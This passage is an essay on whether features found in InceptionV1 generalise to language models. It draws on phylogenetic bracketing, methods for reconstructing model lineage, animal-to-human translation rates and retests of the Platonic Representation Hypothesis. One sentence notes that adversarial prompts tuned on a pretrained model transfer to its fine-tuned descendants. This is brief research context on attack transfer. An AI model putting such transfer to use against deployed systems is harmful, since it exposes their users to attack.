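Biologists call a similarity between two species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it arose separately in each. Phylogenetic bracketing requires homology. Levy and Currie describe it as reasoning backwards from living species to their ancestor, then forwards from the ancestor to the target. Because organisms copy their genes accurately, a trait in the ancestor is likely to survive in its descendants, so biologists don't have to know what the trait is for or compare its causes across species.

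If birds and crocodiles had each evolved a trait separately, their common ancestor might have lacked it, and we couldn't infer from them that dinosaurs had it. To argue that dinosaurs had it anyway, someone would need to say what pressure produced the trait in both living groups, show that dinosaurs were under the same pressure, and give some reason to think they would have responded in the same way. Similar pressures don't guarantee similar responses. *Wing Musculature Reconstruction in Extinct Flightless Auks* reports that these birds, which swam with their wings as penguins do, had only partly converged on penguin muscles because the two groups started from different ancestors.

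Ancestry is also less useful when genes pass between unrelated organisms, as they can in bacteria. A bacterium's place in the family tree is a poor guide to genes it acquired this way, so some microbiologists doubt that findings in *E. coli* generalise across single-celled life the way findings in flies generalise across animals.

### What a network could inherit

Inherited weights are the closest match to genes. Developers fine-tune a model by making an exact copy of its weights and training the copy a little further. The copy starts with all of the parent's features and circuits, and keeps those that the extra training doesn't destroy. In this sense, a frontier assistant is a descendant of the pretrained model that its developer fine-tuned.

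Developers also copy architectures, but a network with a copied architecture starts from random weights and has to learn every feature. It inherits only constraints on what it can easily learn, which is closer to inheriting a body plan than a particular muscle.

Training data are more like an environment than an ancestor. Two networks trained on exactly the same photographs may both develop curve detectors through convergence, just as sharks and dolphins both became streamlined because they live in water.

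The optimiser is the weakest candidate because InceptionV1 and nearly every language model were trained with some form of gradient descent. A cause shared by almost all networks could explain a property they all have, but it can't explain why one group has a property that another lacks, so it provides no tree for phylogenetic bracketing.

### Family trees of language models

Several teams have tried to reconstruct how language models are related, mostly because developers don't always say what they built a model from. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They treated each prompt as a gene, the text that a model adds to it as a variant of that gene, and the model as a population in which some variants are commoner than others. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's answers to prompt g that are a, the similarity of two models is

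S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all prompts and answers. S is 1 for two models that answer in the same proportions and 0 for two that never give the same answer. An algorithm then turns the distances, −log S, into a tree.

The prompts were lines of mathematics or code, cut off partway. Prompts that every model completes identically, such as "May the force be with", would not have distinguished the models. About 128 prompts with 32 answers to each gave a good compromise between cost and accuracy. Yax and colleagues compared only the first four characters of each answer because models divide words into tokens differently.

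For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the mathematics prompts recovered exactly the tree that the developers had disclosed, while the code prompts produced the right branches but misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped models by their known families.

The exceptions were OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which came out mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that each learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. These models come from different developers and aren't fine-tuned copies of one another. The method measures how similarly models write, and it can't distinguish similarity inherited from a shared ancestor from similarity learned from similar data. It also places every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its own descendants instead of as their ancestor.

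Yax and colleagues then used similarity to predict scores on six standard benchmarks. They left out one whole family at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, so the method explained about half of the variation. Similarity can therefore support useful predictions without shared weights. But the method predicted test scores from outputs, and two models can get the same score through different internal computations.

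Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, went after actual descent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the examples it trained on, and its descendants keep much of that increase. For a task τ, they calculated

δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

where S_m(x, y) is the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the answer y after the prompt x. If f is the parent of m, δ should be clearly positive for one task, the one that turned f into m. If f is a more distant ancestor, it should be positive for two or more, and if f is a descendant, it should be negative. The method picks the tree that best fits these differences overall.

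On 25 trees that the team built itself, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when it could use the original training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The method works without the weights, but it needs a list of every task that went into the tree, which an outsider often won't have.

The team's interest in ancestry was practical, because models inherit weaknesses from the models they are fine-tuned from. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts tuned against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on an unrelated model. Homology supports this kind of inference. An attacker has good reason to expect the weakness in a descendant without studying that descendant or knowing why the weakness exists.

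Something close to Witmer's full method should work for models that share weights. Suppose two open models descend from the same pretrained model, and both contain a circuit that produces a distinctive pattern of answers. If a closed model from the same family shows that pattern, researchers can treat it like the mark on the bone and have decent grounds to infer that the model contains the circuit. They would still have to show that other mechanisms don't produce the same answers, because a shared function doesn't by itself establish a shared mechanism.

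Transfer between branches also complicates these trees. Developers sometimes average the weights of several models, which gives the merged model two or more parents, so Ogawa and colleagues leave merged models out. Developers also use distillation, in which a new network with fresh weights is trained to imitate another's outputs. The new network then behaves like the original without inheriting any of its weights.

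### Similar without being related

A comparison of the weights themselves can separate relatives from imitators. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, studied networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. The residual stream of a transformer depends on the same arrangement. They multiplied the weight matrices that lead into and out of each block to get a single d-by-d matrix M, and split it in two:

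M = (tr(M)/d) I + E

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and E is the remainder. Trained networks with skip connections tend to have an unusually large identity part. This was true of all six language model families examined, and of vision and speech networks.

Unrelated networks share this identity part, so it is useless as evidence of descent. A test using it alone scored 0.417, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The remainder E is specific to a training run, so Thakur and Khoury compared the remainders of two models block by block and averaged the results into a score that is near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

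Llama-2-7B's chat version scored 0.995 against the original model. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336, so the signs of ancestry fade but can remain detectable. Seven models that other groups had trained from scratch with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. In a separate experiment with small language models, distilled students averaged 0.002, although distillation had made them agree with their teachers more often.

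This test requires networks with matching dimensions, so it can't compare InceptionV1 with a language model. It is also unnecessary there, because the two started from separate random weights and no weights were copied between them, so neither descends from the other. A multimodal model may contain an image encoder that developers first trained separately, and that component does have a vision network as its ancestor. A text-only model has no such ancestor, so any similarity to InceptionV1 has to come from shared design or convergence.

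The identity part of M illustrates how much shared design can explain. To find out where it comes from, Thakur and Khoury trained two 24-layer networks to similar performance, one with skip connections and one without. They then tried to work out from the identity part alone which incoming and outgoing matrices belonged to the same block. They matched all the pairs in the network with skip connections and 3% in the one without, which is no better than chance. The matching also failed on networks with random weights, so training produces the property, but only when the network has skip connections.

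Transformers took their skip connections from ResNet, an image classifier, so language models inherited part of their design from a vision network. A researcher who had found the identity part in a ResNet could reasonably have expected it in GPT-2. InceptionV1, an earlier vision network without skip connections, would have been the wrong network to study. For properties that depend on architecture, whether a network has the relevant component matters much more than whether it is a vision network.

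Most of what researchers have found in InceptionV1 does not have such a clear cause. When they propose that language models also detect two cases separately and then merge them, they can't point to a shared component that produces the pattern. They have to argue that both kinds of training reward the pattern and that such different networks would converge on it. Comparisons of what separately trained vision and language networks represent provide some evidence for convergence.

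### Does a frontier model fall inside the bracket?

A researcher who finds the same property in InceptionV1 and in a small language model such as GPT-2 Small might be tempted to treat the two models as the crocodile and the bird, with a frontier model as the dinosaur between them.

The frontier model is far larger than either of the two small networks, learned from far more data, and went through post-training, which neither of them did. It is therefore not between them in any obvious sense.

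In biology, a phylogenetic bracket can hold even for an animal larger than the living species used to form it. *Tyrannosaurus* was heavier than any living bird or crocodile, but the bracket still holds because it depends on the order in which lineages split, not on size. A bracket of neural networks has no such tree of inheritance, so the researcher has to interpolate, assuming that whatever holds at two points on a scale also holds between them. Interpolation can't help with a model outside that range.

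Biologists sometimes extrapolate beyond the range of the relatives they can study. The colossal squid, which weighs up to about half a ton, lives too deep to observe, and nobody has a live one to measure. Levy and Currie describe how Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from smaller squid of the same family. The estimate suggested that the colossal squid needs much less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and so probably waits for its prey instead of chasing it. Rosa and Seibel had measurements from relatives of several sizes, a general theory of how metabolism changes with size, and common descent to justify using both.

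To do the same for language models, a researcher would want to measure one property in a series of models of increasing size and explain why it changes. InceptionV1 adds little to such a series because it differs from the other models in almost every way, not just size.

The bracket looks better for training data. Many frontier models are trained on both text and images, so their data include the kinds used to train the two small networks. If a property appears in a network trained only on photographs and in another trained only on text, it would be a little surprising if training on both removed it. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on convergence and doesn't account for size or post-training.

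A proper bracket for a frontier model would consist of models related to it through their weights, namely the pretrained model it came from and other models fine-tuned from that same pretrained model. Developers of closed models rarely release these relatives, so bracketing is most practical for people who already have the frontier model, and they need it least because they can study that model directly.

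### How much a second network adds

The small language model is still worth studying because a property found in two networks is more likely to be general than a property found in one. How much more likely depends on whether the second network provides independent evidence.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Say that a property is as likely as not to be general, meaning that most networks have it. If it is general, a researcher who examines a network will see it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, there is still a 0.3 chance of seeing it, because some networks have it anyway and researchers sometimes misread what they find. After one positive result, the probability that the property is general is

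(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A second positive result from an independent network multiplies in the same way:

(0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.9

But if the second network is effectively a copy of the first, it was bound to give the same result, and the probability stays at 0.75.

| Result | Probability that the property is general |
|---|---|
| No network examined | 0.50 |
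| One network has it | 0.75 |
| Two independent networks have it | 0.90 |
| Two networks have it, but one is effectively a copy | 0.75 |
| Two networks have it, with an even chance that one is effectively a copy | 0.81 |
| One of two independent networks has it and the other does not | 0.30 |

With these numbers, one failure to find a feature outweighs one success, because a general feature would rarely be missing. So it is a serious problem if researchers report only the networks where they found the feature.

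Until the 1980s, biologists commonly treated each species as an independent observation when they looked for links between traits, such as tooth size and body size in mammals. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1985 why this is wrong. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) illustrates his point with 200 species that descend from two ancestors, each of which left 100 identical daughter species, so measuring all 200 gives only two independent observations. Some of Felsenstein's reviewers found this too bleak and wanted a method that didn't require a family tree, but he declined to provide one.

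Fine-tuned models are a close parallel. A property found in a hundred descendants of Llama-2 may well be inherited from Llama-2. Thakur and Khoury allow for this in their statistics by counting the separately trained original models rather than the comparisons between them.

Training networks separately from random weights removes this kind of dependence but leaves others. Whether species count as independent can also vary with the trait. Arcadia Science notes that in the gene biologists often use to identify animals, even sibling species can differ at over half of the sites, while distantly related plants can have almost the same sequence. A thousand sequences may therefore be worth nearly a thousand observations in animals but only a few in plants. Similarly, two networks trained on ImageNet with different random seeds may be independent evidence about the effect of the starting weights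 but not about the effect of training on photographs.

This changes how strong the best evidence for universality is. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers. If these were independent tests with the numbers above, the probability that the property is general would be nearly 0.99. That calculation is reasonable for the claim that image classifiers in general have such detectors, though the true figure should be lower because all four learned from photographs.

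Finding a property in more image classifiers may not make it more likely that language models share it. Suppose the pattern of handling two cases separately and then merging them is either general to all networks or peculiar to networks that process images, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If an image classifier would show the pattern with probability 0.9 either way, finding it in one classifier, or in forty, leaves those probabilities unchanged. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a network that doesn't process images. If a text-only model would show the pattern with probability 0.9 if it were general and 0.3 if it were not, finding it in one such model would raise the probability that it is general to 0.75.

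The chance that a particular frontier model has the property is lower than 0.9. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, compared with 0.6 before anyone examined a network. This calculation assumes that the frontier model is drawn from the same class as the two small networks, which is what the bracket was supposed to justify. A researcher who has studied InceptionV1 and can study only one more network would learn most about frontier models from a text transformer, preferably a large one, and very little from another classifier trained on ImageNet.

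## How often animal results fail in humans, and what the rates mean for networks

Shared ancestry or similar training can make an extrapolation reasonable, but neither shows how often such extrapolations are right. Medical researchers have tried to measure this for animal studies. Their best-known figure is that regulators eventually approve only about 5% of the treatments tested in animals. This doesn't imply that nineteen out of twenty findings in InceptionV1 will fail in a language model, mainly because the 5% counts regulatory approvals rather than animal results that held in humans.

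### From animal tests to approval

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) collected 122 reviews of whether treatments carry over from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Because treatments take years to get through trials, the paper's main figures use only the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Half of these reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised controlled trial (where chance decides who gets the treatment), and 5% were approved.

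The same paper reports 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to contradict the 5%. This second figure covers only 62 treatments, each with at least five animal studies. For each treatment, the team compared two shares and then pooled the ratios:

ratio = (share of human studies with a positive result) / (share of animal studies with a positive result)

(The methods section describes the inverse of this ratio, but only this version gives a figure below one.) Overall, 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials were positive.

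A pooled ratio of 0.86 is an average across treatments, so it does not mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. Suppose one treatment has a ratio of 0.5 and another 1.5. Such analyses usually average ratios on a logarithmic scale, which gives √(0.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.87, even though the animal studies were a poor guide to both treatments.

The two figures also describe different stages. Many early human studies are small and have no control group, and Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if its authors did. Half of the 281 treatments had no human study, so their animal results could not be compared with human ones. Of the treatments that reached a randomised trial, about one in eight was approved. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early human trials share weaknesses, which would explain why their results agree and why so few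 treatments pass stricter testing.

The 5% also averages over diseases with very different approval rates. Regulators approved 1% of the 166 treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, and 20% of the 15 treatments for cancer. Without circulatory diseases, the overall rate would be roughly 10%.

Approval depends on more than whether a treatment works. In *The 5% Problem*, a review of 86 works that cite the 5% figure, Sueur (2026) argues for replacing animal experiments but accepts that treatments can also fail because of money or manufacturing problems. Ineichen and colleagues calculated the 5% from every treatment that researchers had tested in animals, whether or not it had worked there. Sueur wrongly describes it as a share of the treatments that succeeded in animals.

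### What happens to promising results

In 2006 Hackam and Redelmeier followed up 76 prominent animal studies. According to *Bias During the Evaluation of Animal Studies?*, the studies had appeared in seven leading journals between 1980 and 2000 and had each been cited more than 500 times. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* (Macleod, 2015) reports that randomised trials in people replicated 37% of the results and contradicted 18%, and that nobody had tested the other 45% in such a trial. The success rate is therefore 37% if untested results count as failures, and about two thirds if they are excluded.

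Medical research on people has a record similar to that two-thirds rate. *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* followed up 45 famous clinical studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later studies replicated 44% of them, contradicted 16% and found weaker effects for another 16%. The remaining 24% went largely unchallenged. Of the claims that were tested, about 59% held up fully. The two follow-ups used different criteria, so I wouldn't compare the exact numbers closely, but clearly a result can fail to hold up even when the species stays the same.

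Stroke research has some of the worst figures. Macleod reports that of 374 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals with strokes, only one, the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, went on to help patients. (Other reviewers also count aspirin.) The 374 figure comes from *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006), which found that only 97 treatments had been tested in both animals and humans. At least 277 of the 374 had therefore never been tested in patients. One or two successes out of 97 is still only a 1% or 2% success rate.

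O'Collins and colleagues also found that doctors had not tried the drugs that did best in animals. Treatments tried in patients had reduced the area of brain damage in animals by 31% on average, compared with 24% for treatments never tried in patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. For about half of the treatments given to patients, the first report of human use came before the first report from the main type of animal experiment, so those results could not have been the reason for trying the drug.

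The newest count, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, September 2026), examined 1,257 studies of acute injuries, such as burns and damaged spinal cords, in rodents and other small animals. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. These trials involved 83 drugs with known outcomes, and regulators approved three of them (3.6%) as new treatments for the injury tested. Another 29 had approval for some other condition, which the paper reasonably did not count as a success for the animal model. Because all 83 drugs had already reached trials, the matching figure from Ineichen and colleagues is about 10%, not 5%. Half of their treatments reached a human study, and a tenth of those won approval.

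### Four success rates from the same drugs

Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, looked for every publication that had measured how well animal results agreed with human ones. They found 121, which reported success rates from 0% to 100%. Of these, 77 dealt with how the body absorbs and clears drugs, 28 with side effects and toxicity, and only 16 with whether treatments work or with translation in general.

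A single set of results can also produce several rates. One of the 121 publications covered 287 drugs that researchers had tested in rodents to see whether they caused cancer. The percentages that Leenaars and colleagues give for it correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Carcinogenic in people | Not carcinogenic in people |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenic in rodents | 32 | 129 |
| Not carcinogenic in rodents | 12 | 114 |

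- Sensitivity is the share of human carcinogens that the rodent tests caught: 32/44 = 73%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of rodent carcinogens that were also human carcinogens: 32/161 = 20%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of drugs cleared in rodents that were also safe in this respect for people: 114/126 = 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all drugs on which rodents and people agreed: 146/287 = 51%.

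The 90% and the 20% are both correct, so supporters of animal testing can quote the first and critics the second. A researcher who has found something in InceptionV1 and wants to know whether a language model has it too needs the positive predictive value. Sensitivity measures the share of what is in the language model that a study of InceptionV1 would have found.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the trait is in the target. Only 44 of the 287 drugs were carcinogenic in people. If half of them had been, rodent tests with the same error rates would have had a positive predictive value of 58% instead of 20%. Similarly, a property that nearly every network has will seem to transfer well from InceptionV1, even if studying InceptionV1 doesn't help predict which networks have it.

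Reviewers can count the same six cases differently. Perel and colleagues compared 228 animal studies of six treatments with the results in people. *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions* counts their results as two agreements, one partial agreement and three disagreements. Leenaars and colleagues count three agreements and three disagreements.

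### The dispute over inflammation in mice

A dispute about whether mice are good models of human inflammation shows most clearly how much the analysis matters. Before it began, more than 150 clinical trials of drugs developed in animals had failed to control inflammation in severely injured patients, according to *Evidence-Based Translation for the Genomic Responses of Murine Models*.

In 2013 Seok and colleagues compared how the activity of about 5,000 human genes and their mouse counterparts changes after burns, injuries and exposure to bacterial toxins. *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary from the same year, describes the correlation between humans and mice as virtually absent and cites this as a reason to distrust mouse models in other fields too. Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and in 2015 published the opposite conclusion, that mouse responses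 "greatly mimic" human ones.

The difference came mostly from which genes each team compared. As *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* explains, Seok and colleagues compared the genes that changed in human patients, regardless of how those genes responded in mice. Takao and Miyakawa compared only the genes that changed significantly in both species.

Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 700 of them barely respond and 300 change clearly, 270 of these in the same direction as in people. Agreement across all 1,000 will be weak, because most of the mouse values are close to noise, but among the 300 it will be 90%. Both calculations are correct, but the second leaves out the 700 genes that barely respond in mice, and missing responses are one of the main ways mouse results can be misleading.

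Neither choice quite fits a mouse researcher's situation. The researcher would want to start from all the genes that changed in mice, without yet knowing what those genes do in people.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, thought both teams had relied too heavily on cutoffs for individual genes. When they applied Takao and Miyakawa's approach to more of the data, 121 of 137 comparisons were significantly correlated, too many for the method to distinguish a good mouse model from a bad one. They therefore used all the measured genes, grouped them into pathways (sets of genes that work together), and checked how well the pathways that changed in one data set predicted those that changed in another.

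| Data sets compared | Average predictive value | Increase over chance | Comparisons with significant overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 61% | 35% | 96% |
| Mouse with mouse | 44% | 11% | 47% |
| Human with mouse | 48% | 19% | 57% |

The mouse experiments agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with the human data, so whether "the mouse" resembles the human is too broad a question. Mice that researchers had injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or whose gut they had punctured, matched most of the human data well, with an average predictive value of 62%. Mice given a bacterial toxin through a feeding tube did not match at all. The 62% is probably slightly too high, because Weidner and colleagues picked out the best mouse models using the same data on which they scored them.

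Researchers who compare two neural networks face the same choice of what to include. If they match only the features that are clearly present in both, the networks will look alike. If they instead look for every InceptionV1 feature in the other network, they will also have to count the ones they don't find.

### Human genes in yeast

Treatments are a hard test of an animal model, and research on basic cell machinery has done much better. Yeast and humans have evolved separately for about a billion years (Laurent, Young and colleagues, 2015, *Efforts to make and apply humanized yeast*). *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* reports that they still share more than 2,000 genes, or about 30% of the yeast genome.

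Biologists can test directly whether such a gene still does the same job. They insert the human version of a gene that yeast cannot live without, and delete or switch off the yeast's own copy. The yeast grows into colonies if the human gene can do the job and dies if it can't. *From beer to breadboards* describes an early case from 1985, in which yeast without its own RAS genes could not germinate until researchers gave it a RAS gene that was part mammalian and part yeast.

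In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and colleagues systematically tested whether human genes could replace 414 essential yeast genes. The human version kept the yeast alive in nearly half of the cases. The similarity between the two genes only partly predicted whether the swap would work. The process the gene belonged to was a better predictor. Human genes for making sterols, a family of fats that includes cholesterol, mostly worked in yeast, while those that start the copying of DNA mostly did not. The group later studied yeast genes that have several human counterparts, and *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence* (Laurent, Garge and colleagues, 2020) found that these counterparts had diverged from one another in function.

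The yeast swaps worked nearly half the time, far more often than the 5% for drugs, even though yeast and people are much more distantly related than mice and people. But the yeast tests were much easier to pass, because a human gene only had to keep a cell alive, whereas a drug has to make a sick person better without doing too much harm. The team also chose genes that both species had inherited from a common ancestor, an advantage that InceptionV1 and a language model don't have, and about half of the swaps still failed.

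The pattern by process is probably more useful for networks than the overall rate. If findings from InceptionV1 carry over to language models at all, most claims about one kind of mechanism may hold while most claims about another fail, and an average over both kinds would misstate the rate for each.

### Why animal results fail

When animal results fail in humans, researchers usually blame a mixture of weak experiments, selective publication, artificial disease models and real differences between species. Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010), in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, add that some clinical trials were too small, or gave the drug too late, to test it fairly. Most of these causes have a counterpart in interpretability.

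Weak experiments may explain some of these failures. Many animal researchers do not assign animals to groups at random, or they know which animals got the drug when they judge the outcome. In a sample of 290 emergency medicine studies that Macleod describes, those that took neither precaution had about five times the odds of a positive result compared with those that took both. The evidence is less clear for stroke, where van der Worp and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 15,635 animals that found no significant effect of randomisation or blinding. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they decide what a neuron detects while looking at its activations. Cammarata avoided this with the curve detectors by sorting the images before seeing how strongly the neuron had fired.

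Macleod cites an estimate that about one in six animal experiments on stroke goes unpublished, and that this selective publication makes treatments look about 30% more effective than they are. In another analysis, of 4,445 experiments on neurological diseases, 1,719 had significant results when only 919 were expected to. The early evidence for universality in vision networks could be biased in the same way, because it doesn't include a count of failed searches.

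Animal results can also fail in humans because the disease models are artificial. Researchers often test stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, although most patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received a drug after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. The nearest equivalent in AI is a language model with a planted fault. This problem applies less to InceptionV1, a vision classifier with no planted fault, although recovering its curve detectors is also an easy test for an interpretability tool.

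Some animal results fail in humans because the species differ. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents. Better rodent experiments would not have revealed it. Similarly, InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so studying it more carefully will not reveal how they behave.

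Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity* argues that better-run animal experiments would not be enough to make results carry over to humans. Sueur agrees, on the grounds that more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. I don't think that conclusion follows, because if bias inflated the earlier results, removing it should make the effects smaller and bring them closer to those in people.

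The drug NXY-059 is better evidence for the pessimists. It reduced brain damage in animals by 43% on average and met all ten of O'Collins and colleagues' criteria for breadth of testing, such as tests in more than one species and laboratory. They singled it out as promising, but it then failed in large human trials. Alteplase, which does work in patients, averaged only 4% in the same table, though one extreme hamster experiment may have lowered that average. However, the ten criteria deliberately left out randomisation and blinding. The failure of NXY-059 therefore shows that broad testing is not enough, but it doesn't show that well-run testing would also have failed to predict the human result.

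For networks, the first two causes are relatively easy to address. Anyone can download InceptionV1, repeat an experiment with the labels hidden, and publish the features they looked for but did not find. Addressing the other two requires work on the language model itself.

### Why 5% is not a base rate for networks

A base rate is useful only if the new case is the same kind as the cases behind the rate. The 5% is the share of treatments that reached approval. The closest equivalent in interpretability would be a tool, first developed on a vision network, that makes a frontier model measurably safer. The claim that language models also store features as directions is much more like the yeast experiments, because it is only about whether a part works in the same way. There is no good reason to expect the same rate for both kinds of result.

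Another problem is that half of the treatments never reached a human study, partly because such studies are expensive and can hurt people. Trying a finding from InceptionV1 on an open-weight language model is cheap and puts nobody at risk, so researchers have much less excuse for leaving it untested. A low success rate also matters less when failed tests are cheap and harmless, except where the target is a closed or future model.

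To get a proper base rate, researchers would have to list findings from vision networks before looking at any language model, define what would count as a match for each, test them all, and publish the failures. Remembered examples of methods that did or did not carry over can't replace this, because successes are easier to remember. The list would also have to be fairly long. If ten of twenty findings held up, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and splitting the twenty into claims about features, general structure and methods would leave too few of each to draw many conclusions.

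## Do vision and language networks learn the same features?

Researchers compare vision and language networks mostly by looking at which things each network represents as similar, because there is no obvious way to pair up individual neurons. When the models were trained separately, these similarities match fairly well for broad kinds of things but much less well for details.

### Mapping pictures onto words

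*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) compares 14 vision models with 14 language models. The vision models were ResNets, which are convolutional classifiers, and transformers from two families, SegFormer and MAE. MAE learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The language models came from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families.

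For each concept, such as a royal palm, the researchers averaged a vision model's vectors for all the pictures of it. They also averaged a language model's vectors for the name across Wikipedia sentences. If A holds the picture vectors and B the word vectors, Procrustes analysis finds the matrix

Ω = argmin ‖RA − B‖, over all R with RᵀR = I

The condition on R allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the fit can be good only if the concepts already form a similar arrangement in both models. Li and colleagues fitted the map on 70% of the concepts, then used it to move the picture vectors of the remaining concepts into the language model's space. They checked whether the right name was among the nearest of 79,059 candidates.

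The best pair was ResNet-152 and OPT-30B. A correct name was among the nearest 100 words for 64.1% of the unseen concepts, and was the nearest word for about 5%. Random guessing would put a correct name in the nearest 100 about 0.15% of the time. Many of the misses are sensible. For example, the nearest words to pictures of a carabiner mapped from an MAE model included "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver".

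The ResNets scored higher than either family of transformers, and ResNet-152 is a small vision classifier, with about 60 million parameters. Li and colleagues suspect that the labels helped. ImageNet's classes are nouns, so a classifier learns which pictures people group under one word. The test left out the 1,000 classes in the ResNets' training data, but closely related classes could remain. The largest MAE model, which was trained without labels, still scored about 55% with OPT-30B, so labels explain only a small part of the result.

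Averaging all the pictures of a palm removes whatever distinguishes one palm from another, so the method can only detect agreement about categories. It works best for words with one meaning (57% for the best pair, against 25% for words with four or more meanings). The researchers had to fit the map using matched pictures and words, because every algorithm they tried for finding it without such matches failed.

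### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow.

They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture i, they found the k = 10 pictures that a vision model places closest to it, N_V(i), and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption, N_L(i). The score is the average overlap:

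score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)| / k

The score rose as language models got better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks should converge on similar representations because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. These reasons apply badly to InceptionV1, which is small and has one task. The paper limits its argument to systems optimised to do well at many tasks. In its comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker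 ones varied more.

They also found that the overlap between CLIP models and language models fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. The averaging may reconcile this with the ResNets' high scores, because training on labels can blur the differences between two pictures of palms without much changing the average across all palm pictures.

### Retests at larger scale

The hypothesis attracted a lot of retests in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when nothing is shared. Measures that use all the distances give unrelated vectors a positive score when the vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to choose the best match from, so luck plays a larger part. To correct for both, the team shuffled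 the captions repeatedly, took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold τ, and rescaled:

calibrated score = max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the networks place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

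*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that even this agreement is rough. When the pool of pictures grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small pool, two models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a pool of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

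Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. This is the paper's best evidence, because it rules out the explanation that any two models would disagree in so large a pool. The vision and language models still agreed about the nearest 1% of the pool, but that is 150,000 of 15 million pictures. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

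*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to the original hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had reported that the newest language models no longer align better with vision as they improve. Herbst's team found that they do if the captions are clean and informative, even after shortening the captions to a tenth of their length. With good captions the overlap passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. The agreement was mainly in later layers, and about 100 of the thousands of dimensions in each language model held most of it. But this team again used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so its results don't rule out a collapse at finer scales.

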